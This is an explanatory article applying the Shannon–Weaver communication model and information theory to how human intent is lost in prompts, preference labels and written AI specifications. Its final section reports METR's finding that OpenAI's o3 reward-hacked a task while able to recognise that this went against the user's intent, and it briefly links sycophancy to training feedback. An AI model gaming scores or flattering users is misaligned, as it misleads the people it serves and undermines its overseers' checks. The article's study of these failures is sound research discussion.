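# The Shannon–Weaver Model of Communication and the Conveying of Human Intent to AI

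## What did Shannon and Weaver each say about communication?

The Shannon–Weaver model describes communication as a chain. A source chooses a message, an encoder turns it into a signal, the signal crosses a channel where noise may alter it, and a decoder turns the received signal back into a message for a destination. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the scheme in 1948 as part of a mathematical theory of telegraphs, telephones and television, and proved theorems about it. A year later Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, argued in an essay that the theory could also help explain how messages convey meaning and change what people do, though he mostly offered suggestions rather than proofs. The two texts were published together as a book, and the model still carries both names.

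The Shannon–Weaver model is the best-known transmission model of communication, in which a sender passes a message to a receiver. Communication scholars have largely rejected it as an account of how people talk to one another. Some writers on artificial intelligence still use all or part of it to describe alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. In their version, the message is a person's intent, including what the person leaves unsaid. The person encodes this intent in a specification, such as a prompt, a set of ratings or a written code of behaviour, and some of it is lost before the AI acts. Few alignment papers name Shannon and Weaver, and more describe a similar scheme without naming them. How much the comparison can explain depends on what the original theory established.

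### One telephone call

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) split a communication system into five parts. When someone phones a friend and says "Meet me at nine," the caller is the information source. The mouthpiece is the encoder (Shannon's word was "transmitter"), which converts changes in sound pressure into a proportional electrical current. The wire is the channel. Static on the wire is noise, and enough of it can make the friend hear "five" instead of "nine". The earpiece is the decoder (Shannon's "receiver"), which turns the current back into sound. The friend is the destination.

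The boundaries between the parts are partly a matter of choice. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided face-to-face speech differently, with the speaker's brain as source, the vocal system as encoder, and the listener's ear and auditory nerve as decoder. The mathematics applies to either division, provided the analyst can specify the possible messages and their probabilities.

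For Shannon, the engineer's problem was to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. Messages usually mean something, but these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The important point for the engineer is that the source selects the message from a set of possible messages. A telephone company cannot know in advance whether a caller will say "nine" or "five", so it has to build a line that can transmit both. Shannon was limiting the scope of an engineering theory and took no position on how meaning works.

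### Measuring what gets through

If the friend knows only that the caller will name one of 16 equally likely times, the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, where a bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. When some messages are likelier than others, the average uncertainty is the entropy of the source:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and greatest when all the options are equally likely. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, only his formula meets three requirements: it varies smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. Entropy in bits is also the smallest average number of binary digits per symbol needed to encode a source's messages. For example, a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities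 ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, while a code that ignored the probabilities would need two.

Noise leaves the destination partly unsure of the message even after the signal has arrived. Shannon named this leftover uncertainty the equivocation, written here as H(X|Y), with X for the message and Y for the received signal:

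H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Subtracting it from the entropy gives the mutual information, which is how much the signal tells about the message:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon called this quantity the rate of transmission. Textbooks now usually define it as a measure of how far X and Y are from being independent, which is equivalent to Shannon's definition. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit the textbook definition to Robert Fano.

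In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It delivers 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Subtracting the errors therefore overstates what a noisy line delivers. On a line so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input, half the digits still come out right by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin, even though the line delivers no information.

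Shannon also proved a theorem that gives equivocation a second interpretation, as the amount of extra information needed to correct the received message. In the theorem, an observer sees both the original message and the garbled version, and sends corrections over a separate line. These corrections can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the line's capacity equals the equivocation, but not if it is smaller.

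### The limit on a noisy channel

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y)

A standard example comes from MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003): a channel that flips one binary digit in ten, at random. Capacity is reached when zeros and ones are equally common in the input, so that H(X) = 1 bit. Each received digit is then right with probability 0.9, and the equivocation is

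0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The capacity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits per use. An error rate of a tenth has cost nearly half the channel.

Channel capacity matters because of the noisy-channel theorem. If a source produces information at a rate H below the channel's capacity C, some code can make errors as rare as desired. If H is above C, no code can do this, and the equivocation is at least H − C.

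The first half of Shannon's theorem surprised engineers. Before 1948, people generally believed that pushing the error rate towards zero meant pushing the speed towards zero too. The obvious defence against noise is repetition, which slows transmission. Sending every digit three times over MacKay's channel and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%, at a third of the speed. MacKay calculates that it would take about sixty noisy drives holding copies of the same data to match the reliability of a saleable disk drive, which makes about one error in 10¹⁵ digits. Shannon's theorem shows that two drives are enough, because a rate of one half is below the channel's capacity of 0.53. Two would still be enough for one error in 10²⁴. However, the code may have to work on very long blocks of data, perhaps longer than the drives can hold.

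Shannon's proof works by counting. Over a long time T there are about 2^(T·H(X)) likely input sequences, and any one received sequence could have come from about 2^(T·H(X|Y)) of them. If the encoder uses only 2^(T·R) of the inputs, picked at random, at a rate R below C, the chance that a second usable input lies among the possible causes of what arrived is roughly 2^(−T(C−R)), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Random codes are good on average, so at least one good code exists. Shannon acknowledged that the argument does not produce a practical one. Engineers took decades to find codes that work at rates close to C.

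All such codes rely on redundancy, meaning structure in the signal beyond what a noiseless channel would need. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, counting patterns up to about eight letters long, so a reader can correct a telegram with many wrong letters. Redundancy has to suit the noise, and it works only if the decoder knows the pattern. Shannon also distinguished noise from distortion, in which a given input always produces the same altered output. A decoder can completely reverse a distortion only if no two inputs produce the same output, because it couldn't tell from the signal which of the two was sent.

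One further theorem matters for any chain with several links. Suppose X influences Y, and Y influences Z, and Z depends on X only through Y. The data-processing inequality, as TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* gives it, is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing a signal can make it easier to use but cannot add information about its source. Filtering the crackle from a recording of the telephone call may help the friend hear "nine", but if the recording fits "nine" and "five" equally well, no filter can determine which word the caller said. This limit applies only if the friend has no other source of information about the message, such as a letter from the caller.

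### The Bible in one bit

Information, in Weaver's technical sense, depends less on the message a sender picks than on the range of messages the sender could have picked. He illustrated this with a source that chooses between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single relay can signal the choice, with current flowing for the Bible and no current for "Yes". If the two messages are equally likely, the choice carries one bit of information, whichever one the source selects.

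A single pulse of current can make the decoder produce the book of Genesis because the decoder already holds both possible texts and the pulse only selects between them. If the sender wants to say "No", the system has no signal for it, and a better wire would not help. Shannon's paper gives more ordinary examples. Telegraph companies sold standard greetings that were sent as a short string of numbers, and a machine that computes the digits of π need transmit nothing, because a second machine at the receiving end can compute the same digits.

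Capacity therefore limits how finely a signal can select among possible messages, but not how much the selected message contains. That depends on what the sender and receiver shared beforehand. Shannon's theory assumes that they share the list of messages and the code, and does not explain how they came to share them.

### Weaver's three levels

Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) opens with Weaver's essay and then reprints Shannon's paper. According to a footnote, the essay's middle section interprets Shannon's mathematics, while the ideas and form of the first and last sections are Weaver's own. The levels, the extra boxes and the forecast discussed below come from those two sections.

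Weaver defined communication very broadly, as every procedure by which one mind may affect another, and sorted its problems into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can the symbols be transmitted?
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the symbols convey the intended meaning?
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how well does the received meaning lead to the desired conduct?

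In the telephone call, Level A succeeds if the friend hears "nine". Level B fails if the caller meant nine in the morning and the friend thinks of nine in the evening. Level C fails if the friend understands but stays at home.

Weaver thought that talk alone could never settle Level B. If a listener answers "Certainly" to "Do you understand me?", that proves little, because the listener may have misunderstood the question. Weaver illustrated this by putting the exchange into Polish and Japanese. Explanations reduce the difficulty to a tolerable size because they can build on words whose use is already clear in practice, but they remain approximations. On Level C, Weaver observed that "success" and "desired" have no useful meaning without value judgements, but he did not discuss whose judgements those should be. He also conceded that the levels overlap.

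Shannon's theorems concern Level A, but Weaver's boldest claim was that they also bear on Levels B and C. The stronger part of this claim is that Levels B and C can use only the accuracy that Level A makes possible, so any limit found at Level A applies to them too. Weaver argued this informally, but the data-processing inequality supports it. If the signal is the only path from the speaker's meaning to the listener's conduct, the conduct cannot carry more information about the meaning than the signal did. However, a flawless line does not guarantee that the listener will understand or obey. The weaker part is Weaver's further statement that Shannon's account of transmitting symbols already explains meaning and conduct "to a significant degree", which no theorem supports.

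Weaver imagined adding two boxes to the diagram. The first, labelled "semantic noise", sits between the source and the encoder and stands for distortions of meaning that the source does not intend but that still affect the destination. Weaver renamed Shannon's original noise "engineering noise". The second box, a "semantic receiver", sits between the decoder and the destination and decodes the message a second time, matching its meaning to what the particular audience can take in. A speaker might also adjust a message in advance so that the message plus semantic noise adds up to the meaning the speaker wants. Weaver gave no way to measure any of these quantities, whereas an engineer can estimate the probability distribution of Shannon's noise by sending test signals.

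Weaver also wrote, more loosely, that a general theory would have to allow for the capacity of the audience as well as that of the channel. He argued "by direct analogy" that overcrowding an audience probably causes error and confusion throughout, rather than the loss of only the surplus. This may well be sound advice for lecturers, but it does not follow from Shannon's theorem. Shannon pointed out in his proof that, above capacity, an encoder can send as much as the channel will carry and drop the rest, which leaves the part it sends almost free of error. Confusion spreads when the encoder tries to send everything.

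Weaver expected the diagram to need changes for Levels B and C, but only "minor additions, and no real revision." He considered it "almost certainly true" that some additions would be needed, and just as likely that they would be minor. He based this forecast on the great generality of the mathematics and the ease with which the diagram had led Shannon to the central problems of engineering. Both are reasons to trust the scheme at Level A, but the essay contains no worked example of meaning or conduct on which to test the forecast.

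## How is intent lost when a person instructs or trains an AI?

The idea that an order to a machine is a message is almost as old as Shannon's theory. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) wrote that giving an order to a machine is "not essentially different" from giving one to a person (the wording is from the 1954 edition). In both cases, the command is a kind of information, "subject to disorganization in transit", and it never arrives more coherent than it left. This informally resembles the data-processing inequality. Wiener also included a return message, which Shannon's basic diagram lacks. People who give orders control the result only if they attend to signs that the recipient has understood and obeyed.

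People now convey their intent to AI systems mainly through prompts, preference labels and written specifications. To collect preference labels, a developer shows raters two outputs and asks which is better. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that it produces more outputs like the preferred ones. Shannon's parts fit the three methods roughly as follows:

| | Prompt | Preference labels | Written specification |
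|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The user | The raters, standing in for the developer | The company that makes the AI |
| Encoder | The user's choice of words | A rater's choice between two outputs | The staff who draft the document |
| Noise | Typing errors, misheard speech | Slips, guesses, misread answers | Training examples that accidentally teach something else |
| Decoder | The trained model | The training algorithm | The training process, then the model |

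Noise in Shannon's sense is a minor problem for prompts, since a prompt nearly always reaches the model exactly as the user typed it. If an AI books a flight for the wrong day because the user never mentioned the day, that detail was missing before the prompt was sent.

Shannon's model fits AI training least well at the decoder. Shannon's engineer designs the encoder and decoder together, before any message is sent. Preference labels change the model that will act on them, and the same labels can produce different behaviour in two models that started out different. One way to make the comparison fit is to treat the training algorithm and the model's starting state as a fixed decoder, and the trained model as the decoded message. Shannon's mathematics then applies, but two of his conditions are still unmet. Nobody has listed the possible intents with their probabilities, and the raters do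 not know the code. A rater who picks the shorter of two answers because it is correct cannot know whether training will reinforce accuracy or brevity.

### How much a label carries

Suppose that a developer's intent is one of 2²⁰ equally likely possibilities, or about a million. Singling it out takes 20 bits. A perfect answer to a well-chosen question supplies one bit, so 20 perfect labels are enough. If each label is right only 75% of the time, and the errors are independent, the equivocation is

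0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits

Each label then carries about 0.19 bits, and identifying the intent reliably takes at least about 106 labels.

In practice the developer would need many more than 106 labels. The simplest way to correct for wrong answers is to ask each of the 20 questions several times and take the majority answer. To get all 20 right about 95% of the time, the developer has to ask each one 27 times, which makes 540 labels. Getting close to 106 would require a more efficient code, in which questions combine many features of the intent, such as whether an odd number of seven conditions hold. Few raters could answer such questions with 75% accuracy.

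Repeating labels works here only because the raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that every rater prefers a confident answer to a hesitant one, whether or not it is correct. They will pick the confident answer whether the developer wants accuracy or confidence, so even a million labels do not reduce the uncertainty about which one the developer wants. In Shannon's terms, this is an irreversible distortion rather than noise. Other biases do less damage. If the developer knows that a rater is always wrong, that rater's labels are as informative as those of a rater who is always right.

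### Can more labels help?

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the same mathematics to training on human feedback in general. In Cao's model, a person's values shape a judgement about the case at hand, and the person then expresses this judgement as feedback. Each step has a limited capacity, so by the data-processing inequality the feedback carries no more information about the values than the step with the lower capacity allows. Cao expects this to be the judgement step, because people have limited time and attention for each case.

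From this Cao derives a lower limit on error. Let M be the number of equally likely targets, meaning things the person might want, and C the capacity of the chain in bits. If a wrong choice of target costs 1 and a right one costs 0, then

error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and a capacity of 4 bits, the error rate is at least 50%. This follows from Fano's inequality, which links uncertainty to mistakes. The target starts out with 10 bits of uncertainty, and the feedback removes at most 4, leaving at least 6. Fano's inequality implies that the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 bit, for whether the decoder's guess is right, plus 10 bits multiplied by the error rate, so the error rate must be at least one half. It can be far higher: if the feedback can take only 16 values, the decoder can name at most 16 of the 1,024 targets, and it is wrong more than 98% of the time.

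The formula also gives the capacity needed for a given accuracy. Limiting error to 10% among 1,024 targets takes at least 8 bits, and this minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of targets. Cao infers that an AI serving people with many different values needs better feedback from them.

Cao's conclusion that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk" rests on a formula that does not include the number of labels, and it does not follow when the labels concern the same target. Cao's decoder receives one feedback signal per target. Two independent 4-bit signals about the same target could carry up to 8 bits between them, and the minimum error would fall to 10%. With three, the formula would no longer rule out perfect accuracy. Cao's training set contains many samples, but the model draws a new target for each one, so the extra samples carry information about other targets. A company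 that collects thousands of comparisons to teach one assistant how to behave is closer to sending many signals about one target.

Cao's theorem assumes that both links operate independently from one sample to the next, so it does not cover the case where a person forms a judgement once and every label repeats it. Cao's conclusion would hold in that case, because all the labels would depend on the person's values through that single judgement, and no number of them could carry more information about those values than it contains. A bias that all raters share has much the same effect.

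Cao also suggests that once feedback has conveyed all it can about people's values, further training fits the quirks of the raters instead, which might explain why models flatter their users. The argument is entirely theoretical, and Cao leaves it to future work to measure anyone's capacity.

### Details that never enter the prompt

Prompts may lose intent most often because users leave out information. For example, a user asks for a competitive analysis of a product without mentioning that it is for enterprise clients, and the model returns a polished analysis of the consumer market. Peng (2026) uses this example in *Intent Signal Theory* to distinguish four things that people often confuse: the user's intent, a structured description of that intent that researchers can score, the prompt, and the output.

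The structured description divides the intent into parts, such as the task, the audience and the tone. Each part has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If the prompt states a part, mᵢ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Peng defines the encoding loss as

L = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

Suppose the task has a weight of 0.4, the audience 0.3, the criteria for comparison 0.2 and the tone 0.1. A prompt that states only the task then has an encoding loss of 0.6. This loss is a score on a weighted checklist rather than a quantity of information in Shannon's sense, and a vague mention of the audience counts as much as a precise one. Peng says the theory is distinct from Shannon's because Shannon dealt with the transmission of signals, not users' intent.

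Peng's main theorem concerns "private" details, those specific to the user. It states that no model can recover a private detail that the prompt leaves out, beyond substituting something generic. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model has nothing to go on except the prompt and what it learned in training.
- The prompt omits the detail.
- The rest of the prompt and the model's training together carry almost no information about the detail.

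By the data-processing inequality, the output then carries almost no information about the detail either. Nearly all of this is already in the third assumption, which in effect says that the detail cannot be recovered from what the model has. The theorem adds only that no further processing can recover it. It does not help a user find out which details are private, and these vary between models because a better model may infer more of what the user left unsaid. Peng accepts that the set of private details changes as models improve. The claim that better models cannot close the gap is true by definition, because it applies only to the details they still cannot infer. The theorem also does not cover models that remember earlier conversations, look things up or ask the user a question.

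*Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) tested how much omission matters, using 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. The full prompt for each task specified eight things, including the purpose, the audience and the method, and seven other versions each left one out. Six models, including the now dated GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs. An AI judge gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 for meeting the user's goal and a fidelity score from 0 to 1 for matching the details in the full prompt.

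The overall and fidelity scores often did not match. Among the Chinese outputs, 25.7% received the top overall score despite a fidelity score below 0.8, as did 58.6% of the 634 English outputs with complete scores. One output received a 5 even though the intended audience was missing.

In a small human check of these results, two of Peng's research collaborators scored 60 outputs. They gave an average of 3.12 to the 25 outputs that had low fidelity but a top overall score of 5.0 from the AI judge. They also gave an average of only 3.90 to another 15 outputs that the judge had scored highly on both measures. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the judge's generally higher scores. The two raters' overall scores also agreed barely more often than chance.

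The study gives fair evidence that a single overall score can hide missing details, but much weaker evidence that leaving a detail out of the prompt causes the loss. Peng predicted that removing a detail would lower fidelity, but this held in 17% of cases in Chinese, 22% in Japanese and none in English. Models also missed details that the prompt did contain. Human raters gave ten outputs from full prompts an average score of only 0.72 for matching the details.

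Both papers disclose that Peng has a commercial interest in the subject. Peng created the eight-part prompt format used in the study and co-founded Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, which develops software for writing structured prompts.

### Distinctions the receiver cannot make

Intent can also be lost when the sender states a detail clearly but the receiver cannot represent it. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) models this with two agents that act in the same environment but have different amounts of memory. An agent with little memory has to treat many different histories as the same. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states sorts histories into 781 classes, while an agent with a single state sorts them into 289.

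The agent with more memory may want different actions in two situations that look identical to the other agent, so it has to keep sending messages that distinguish them. If all the classes are equally common, this takes at least log₂ 781 − log₂ 289, or about 1.4 bits per step. Below that rate, no encoding preserves the sender's intent, even though the channel in Nixon's model has no noise. Shannon assumed a shared list of messages, whereas Nixon works out which distinctions each agent can make and calculates the communication rate needed to make up for the mismatch.

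Nixon's minimum rate applies when the sender is the more capable agent, for instance when an AI explains a situation to a person. It is less useful when a person instructs a more capable AI. In the model, an agent with more memory already makes every distinction the other agent does, so the minimum disappears. The rate also covers only distinctions between situations, not the communication needed to convey what the person wants done in each. Nixon tested the theory in eight simulated environments and describes most of its applications to alignment as qualitative.

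### Rules on paper

A written specification can settle many cases before a rater or user raises them. Two prominent examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 18 August 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as an account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour.

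OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are written for different readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is mainly for people, including OpenAI's own staff, who use it to debate and decide how models should behave. The constitution is mainly for Claude, as Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic also uses it directly in training, to generate examples and rank responses, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). In both cases the company has to encode its intent at least twice, first as prose and then as training material. The second step doesn't have to lose any more of that intent, because the staff who carry it out can ask their colleagues what a passage means. The data-processing inequality would limit them only if the document were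 their only source of information about the intent.

Intent is also lost in drafting. OpenAI describes much of this work as "translation", in which the drafters simplify existing policies and try to keep the intent behind them. More general wording leaves more open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's overarching goals as "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex cases where they conflict. Such goals leave a large equivocation about what to do. The Spec includes more specific rules and worked examples to reduce it.

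OpenAI gives four reasons why its models still depart from the Spec. Training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and never covers every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Only the accidental errors resemble noise, and the last problem can arise even when every training example is correct, because two models can match all the examples and still differ on other cases. OpenAI checks for these departures by testing its models on scenarios drawn from the Spec, which gives it something like Wiener's return message.

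Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that some of the gap is unavoidable, because no specification can fully capture what counts as harm. Young's theorem is

I(O;I) < H(O)

where O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and the second I stands for the information in the specification. The proof sketch runs as follows. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks, and the specification therefore cannot determine it completely. But being external does not imply containing something extra. A caller is external to the friend at the other end of the line, and on a noiseless line the friend still receives the whole message. The general rule is that mutual information is less than or equal to entropy, and Young's argument rules out equality by assuming that something is always missing.

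Young also proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree about what is harmful, but disagreement and H(O) are different quantities. If everyone agrees on which 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful, H(O) is one bit per case even though there is no disagreement.

The paper's medical example is more persuasive than its theorem. In the example, an AI that has to minimise harm must choose between treating one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones. Doctors who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about which choice does less harm. A hospital could write a rule to decide the matter, but the rule would be a new decision, because the people whose intent it is supposed to express have not yet decided what they want.

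## Can an AI work out what was meant, and will it then do it?

When people do know what they want, a receiver can often recover more of it than their words state. Suppose Alice holds a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, all equally likely, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is red", "My object is round" or "My object is blue". She says that it is red. If Bob takes this literally, the triangle and the circle both remain possible, and he has one bit of uncertainty left. If he assumes that Alice chose her words to inform him, he can rule out the circle, because she would have described the circle as "round".

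The channel has no noise, so Bob hears exactly what Alice says. If Alice always picks the most helpful message, each object has its own message, so the equivocation is zero. A literal Bob is still unsure, but only because of how he decodes the message.

The assumption that a speaker chose words in order to be understood is known as a communication prior. Let P₀ be the literal Bob's probabilities, and let the best message for an object be the one that makes him most confident of it. The cleverer Bob then calculates

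P₁(object | message) ∝ P(message is the best one | object) × P₀(object | message)

For the circle, "red" would leave the literal Bob at 50% and "round" would make him certain, so "red" is not the best message and the first factor is 0. For the triangle, "red" is the only true message, so the factor is 1. Bob could then assume that Alice expected him to reason this way and update again, but in this example his answer would stay the same.

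An AI with a communication prior would treat "I want X" as evidence about what the user wants rather than carry it out literally. This works only if the AI has a fairly accurate model of how people choose their words. If Alice is in a hurry and calls the circle red, the cleverer Bob will be wrongly certain of what she meant, while the literal Bob will still be in doubt and may ask. People often don't think through what their words imply, so an AI that assumes people choose their words perfectly will sometimes infer meanings they didn't intend.

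Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to robots in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote, r̃, as evidence about the one the designer intended, r*:

P(r* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M) × P(r*)

M is the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well there, so P(r̃ | r*, M) is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the intended reward that a robot following r̃ would earn in M, and β is how reliable the designer is. In one example, the designer pictures only grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. A robot that takes the written function literally crosses the lava because the function gives no penalty for it. Under inverse reward design, the written function is equally likely whatever the designer thinks of lava, since M contained none. The robot therefore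 doesn't treat the missing penalty as permission, and stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. If it also plans cautiously, it goes around.

### Asking instead of guessing

Language models already guess at much of what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) found that models met about 41% of unstated requirements by default. However, prompts that left requirements unstated were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed.

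Alternatively, the AI can ask what was meant. Conversation analysts use "repair" to mean the ways people catch and fix misunderstandings as they talk. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a finding by Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) that people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, in similar ways across widely separated languages. Shannon's theorem on corrections relied on an observer who could see both the original message and the garbled one. In conversation, the speaker can fill this role only if the listener says or does something that shows what they understood.

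A chatbot's "yes" is very weak evidence that it has understood a request. Weaver thought that a listener's "Certainly, I do" could not certify understanding, and he added a footnote about the horses of Elberfeld, which seemed to have mastered language and mathematics. When an investigator showed that the horses were reacting to movements of the trainer's head, their owner asked them whether they could see such small movements. They spelled out an emphatic "No". A user who asks a chatbot whether it has understood is in a similar position to the owner. It is more useful to have the chatbot restate the request or produce a short draft, because the user can then see any mistake and correct it.

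Abbaschian reports that Corti and Gillespie (2016) also found people less likely to try to repair a misunderstanding when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. Language models have not made up for this. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found that models were about a third as likely as people to ask for clarification.

Newer models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

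An AI agent may ask questions often, but not about what the user left unsaid. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who left out some requirements, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of runs. Across all tasks and models, the agents asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement.

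Asking about a missing requirement often did not help. When an agent asked about one, the final result met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and in 14 of 20 on tasks that involved taking an action. These samples are small, and agents tended to ask more on tasks that were already harder. Sometimes the user's answer was the problem. In one task, an agent asked which year was meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024.

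### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can also go wrong when the user supplies every detail but spreads them over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One of the originals is a maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs, can make 20 an hour, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A second language model, playing the user, then gives the other facts in later messages, at most one per message.

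The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. Models that received all the pieces together in one list scored 95% as well as they did on the original instruction, so splitting it had removed little information, and nearly all of the loss arose in decoding.

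The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues say this happened partly because the models answered before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own earlier answers.

A further test supports this explanation. When the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every piece, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. The redundancy helped, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start. In both cases it had all the information in a single message, so the remaining 14-point gap came from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong guesses.

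Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, and the models in that study are now old. Later work suggests the weakness is common but avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that can look things up. Most still did worse when a question came in pieces, and some found the right evidence but failed to use it. At least one model kept nearly all of its performance.

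Other recent tests show declines that are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Neither test compares giving the model a task all at once with giving it the same task in parts, so the scores may have fallen because the later requests were harder. The judge in *ToolTurns* also did not see the evidence the model had gathered earlier in the dialogue, which could have lowered the model's follow-up scores.

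Users also change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes how leading models treat outdated content as if it still applied. A longer conversation therefore gives a model more information about the user's intent, but also more outdated material to sort out.

### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

Weaver's Level C concerns whether the received meaning leads to the desired conduct, and an AI can fail there after succeeding at Level B. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described such failures in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. After OpenAI's o3 produced a solution of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the solution matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

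o3's answer afterwards shows that the prompt had conveyed enough for it to tell intended behaviour from unintended, though it does not prove that o3 was keeping track of the user's intention while it worked. A clearer prompt might therefore not have helped. One likely explanation for o3's conduct is that training had given it another specification by rewarding high scores, and this may have influenced it more than the prompt did.

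Alignment researchers disagree about whether conveying human values to an AI and making the AI pursue them are separate problems. Some argue that they are the same, because a bit of information is whatever cuts a set of possibilities in half. On this view, developers who cannot use what they know about people's values to narrow down how an AI will behave do not yet have information about those values. Others reply that channel capacity is only an upper bound on success. Two people with a perfect telephone line but no common language have plenty of capacity and still cannot understand each other. Likewise, developers might have an accurate account of what people want but no way to build an AI that acts on it.

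Shannon's definitions support the reply, because mutual information depends on how the signal varies with the message, whether or not anyone can decode it. An inscription in a script nobody can read still carries information about what its writer meant. Those who see a single problem have a stronger argument when they say that the amount of information is not the main difficulty. A camera pointed at almost any street records a great deal of information about human values, but it is mixed with information about everything else, and somebody still has to connect the recording to the values.

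### When sender and receiver want different things

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. LaCroix compares aligning an AI to what economists call principal–agent problems, in which one party acts on another's behalf. A car owner, for example, relies on a mechanic who knows more about the car and may profit from unnecessary repairs. According to LaCroix, such problems arise mainly because one side knows things the other does not, so solving them requires a way to transfer information. More complex problems require a more flexible way to do this, and LaCroix argues that only language is flexible enough, because people can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of new messages.

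The last step is plausible for instructions that nobody could list in advance, although demonstrations and ratings also convey some of what people want. The claim that missing information is the main problem is more doubtful. Part of the car owner's difficulty is that the mechanic wants something different, and o3 could tell what the user wanted. LaCroix claims that language is necessary, not that it is enough, and reward hacking still persists despite today's chatbots' considerable command of language.

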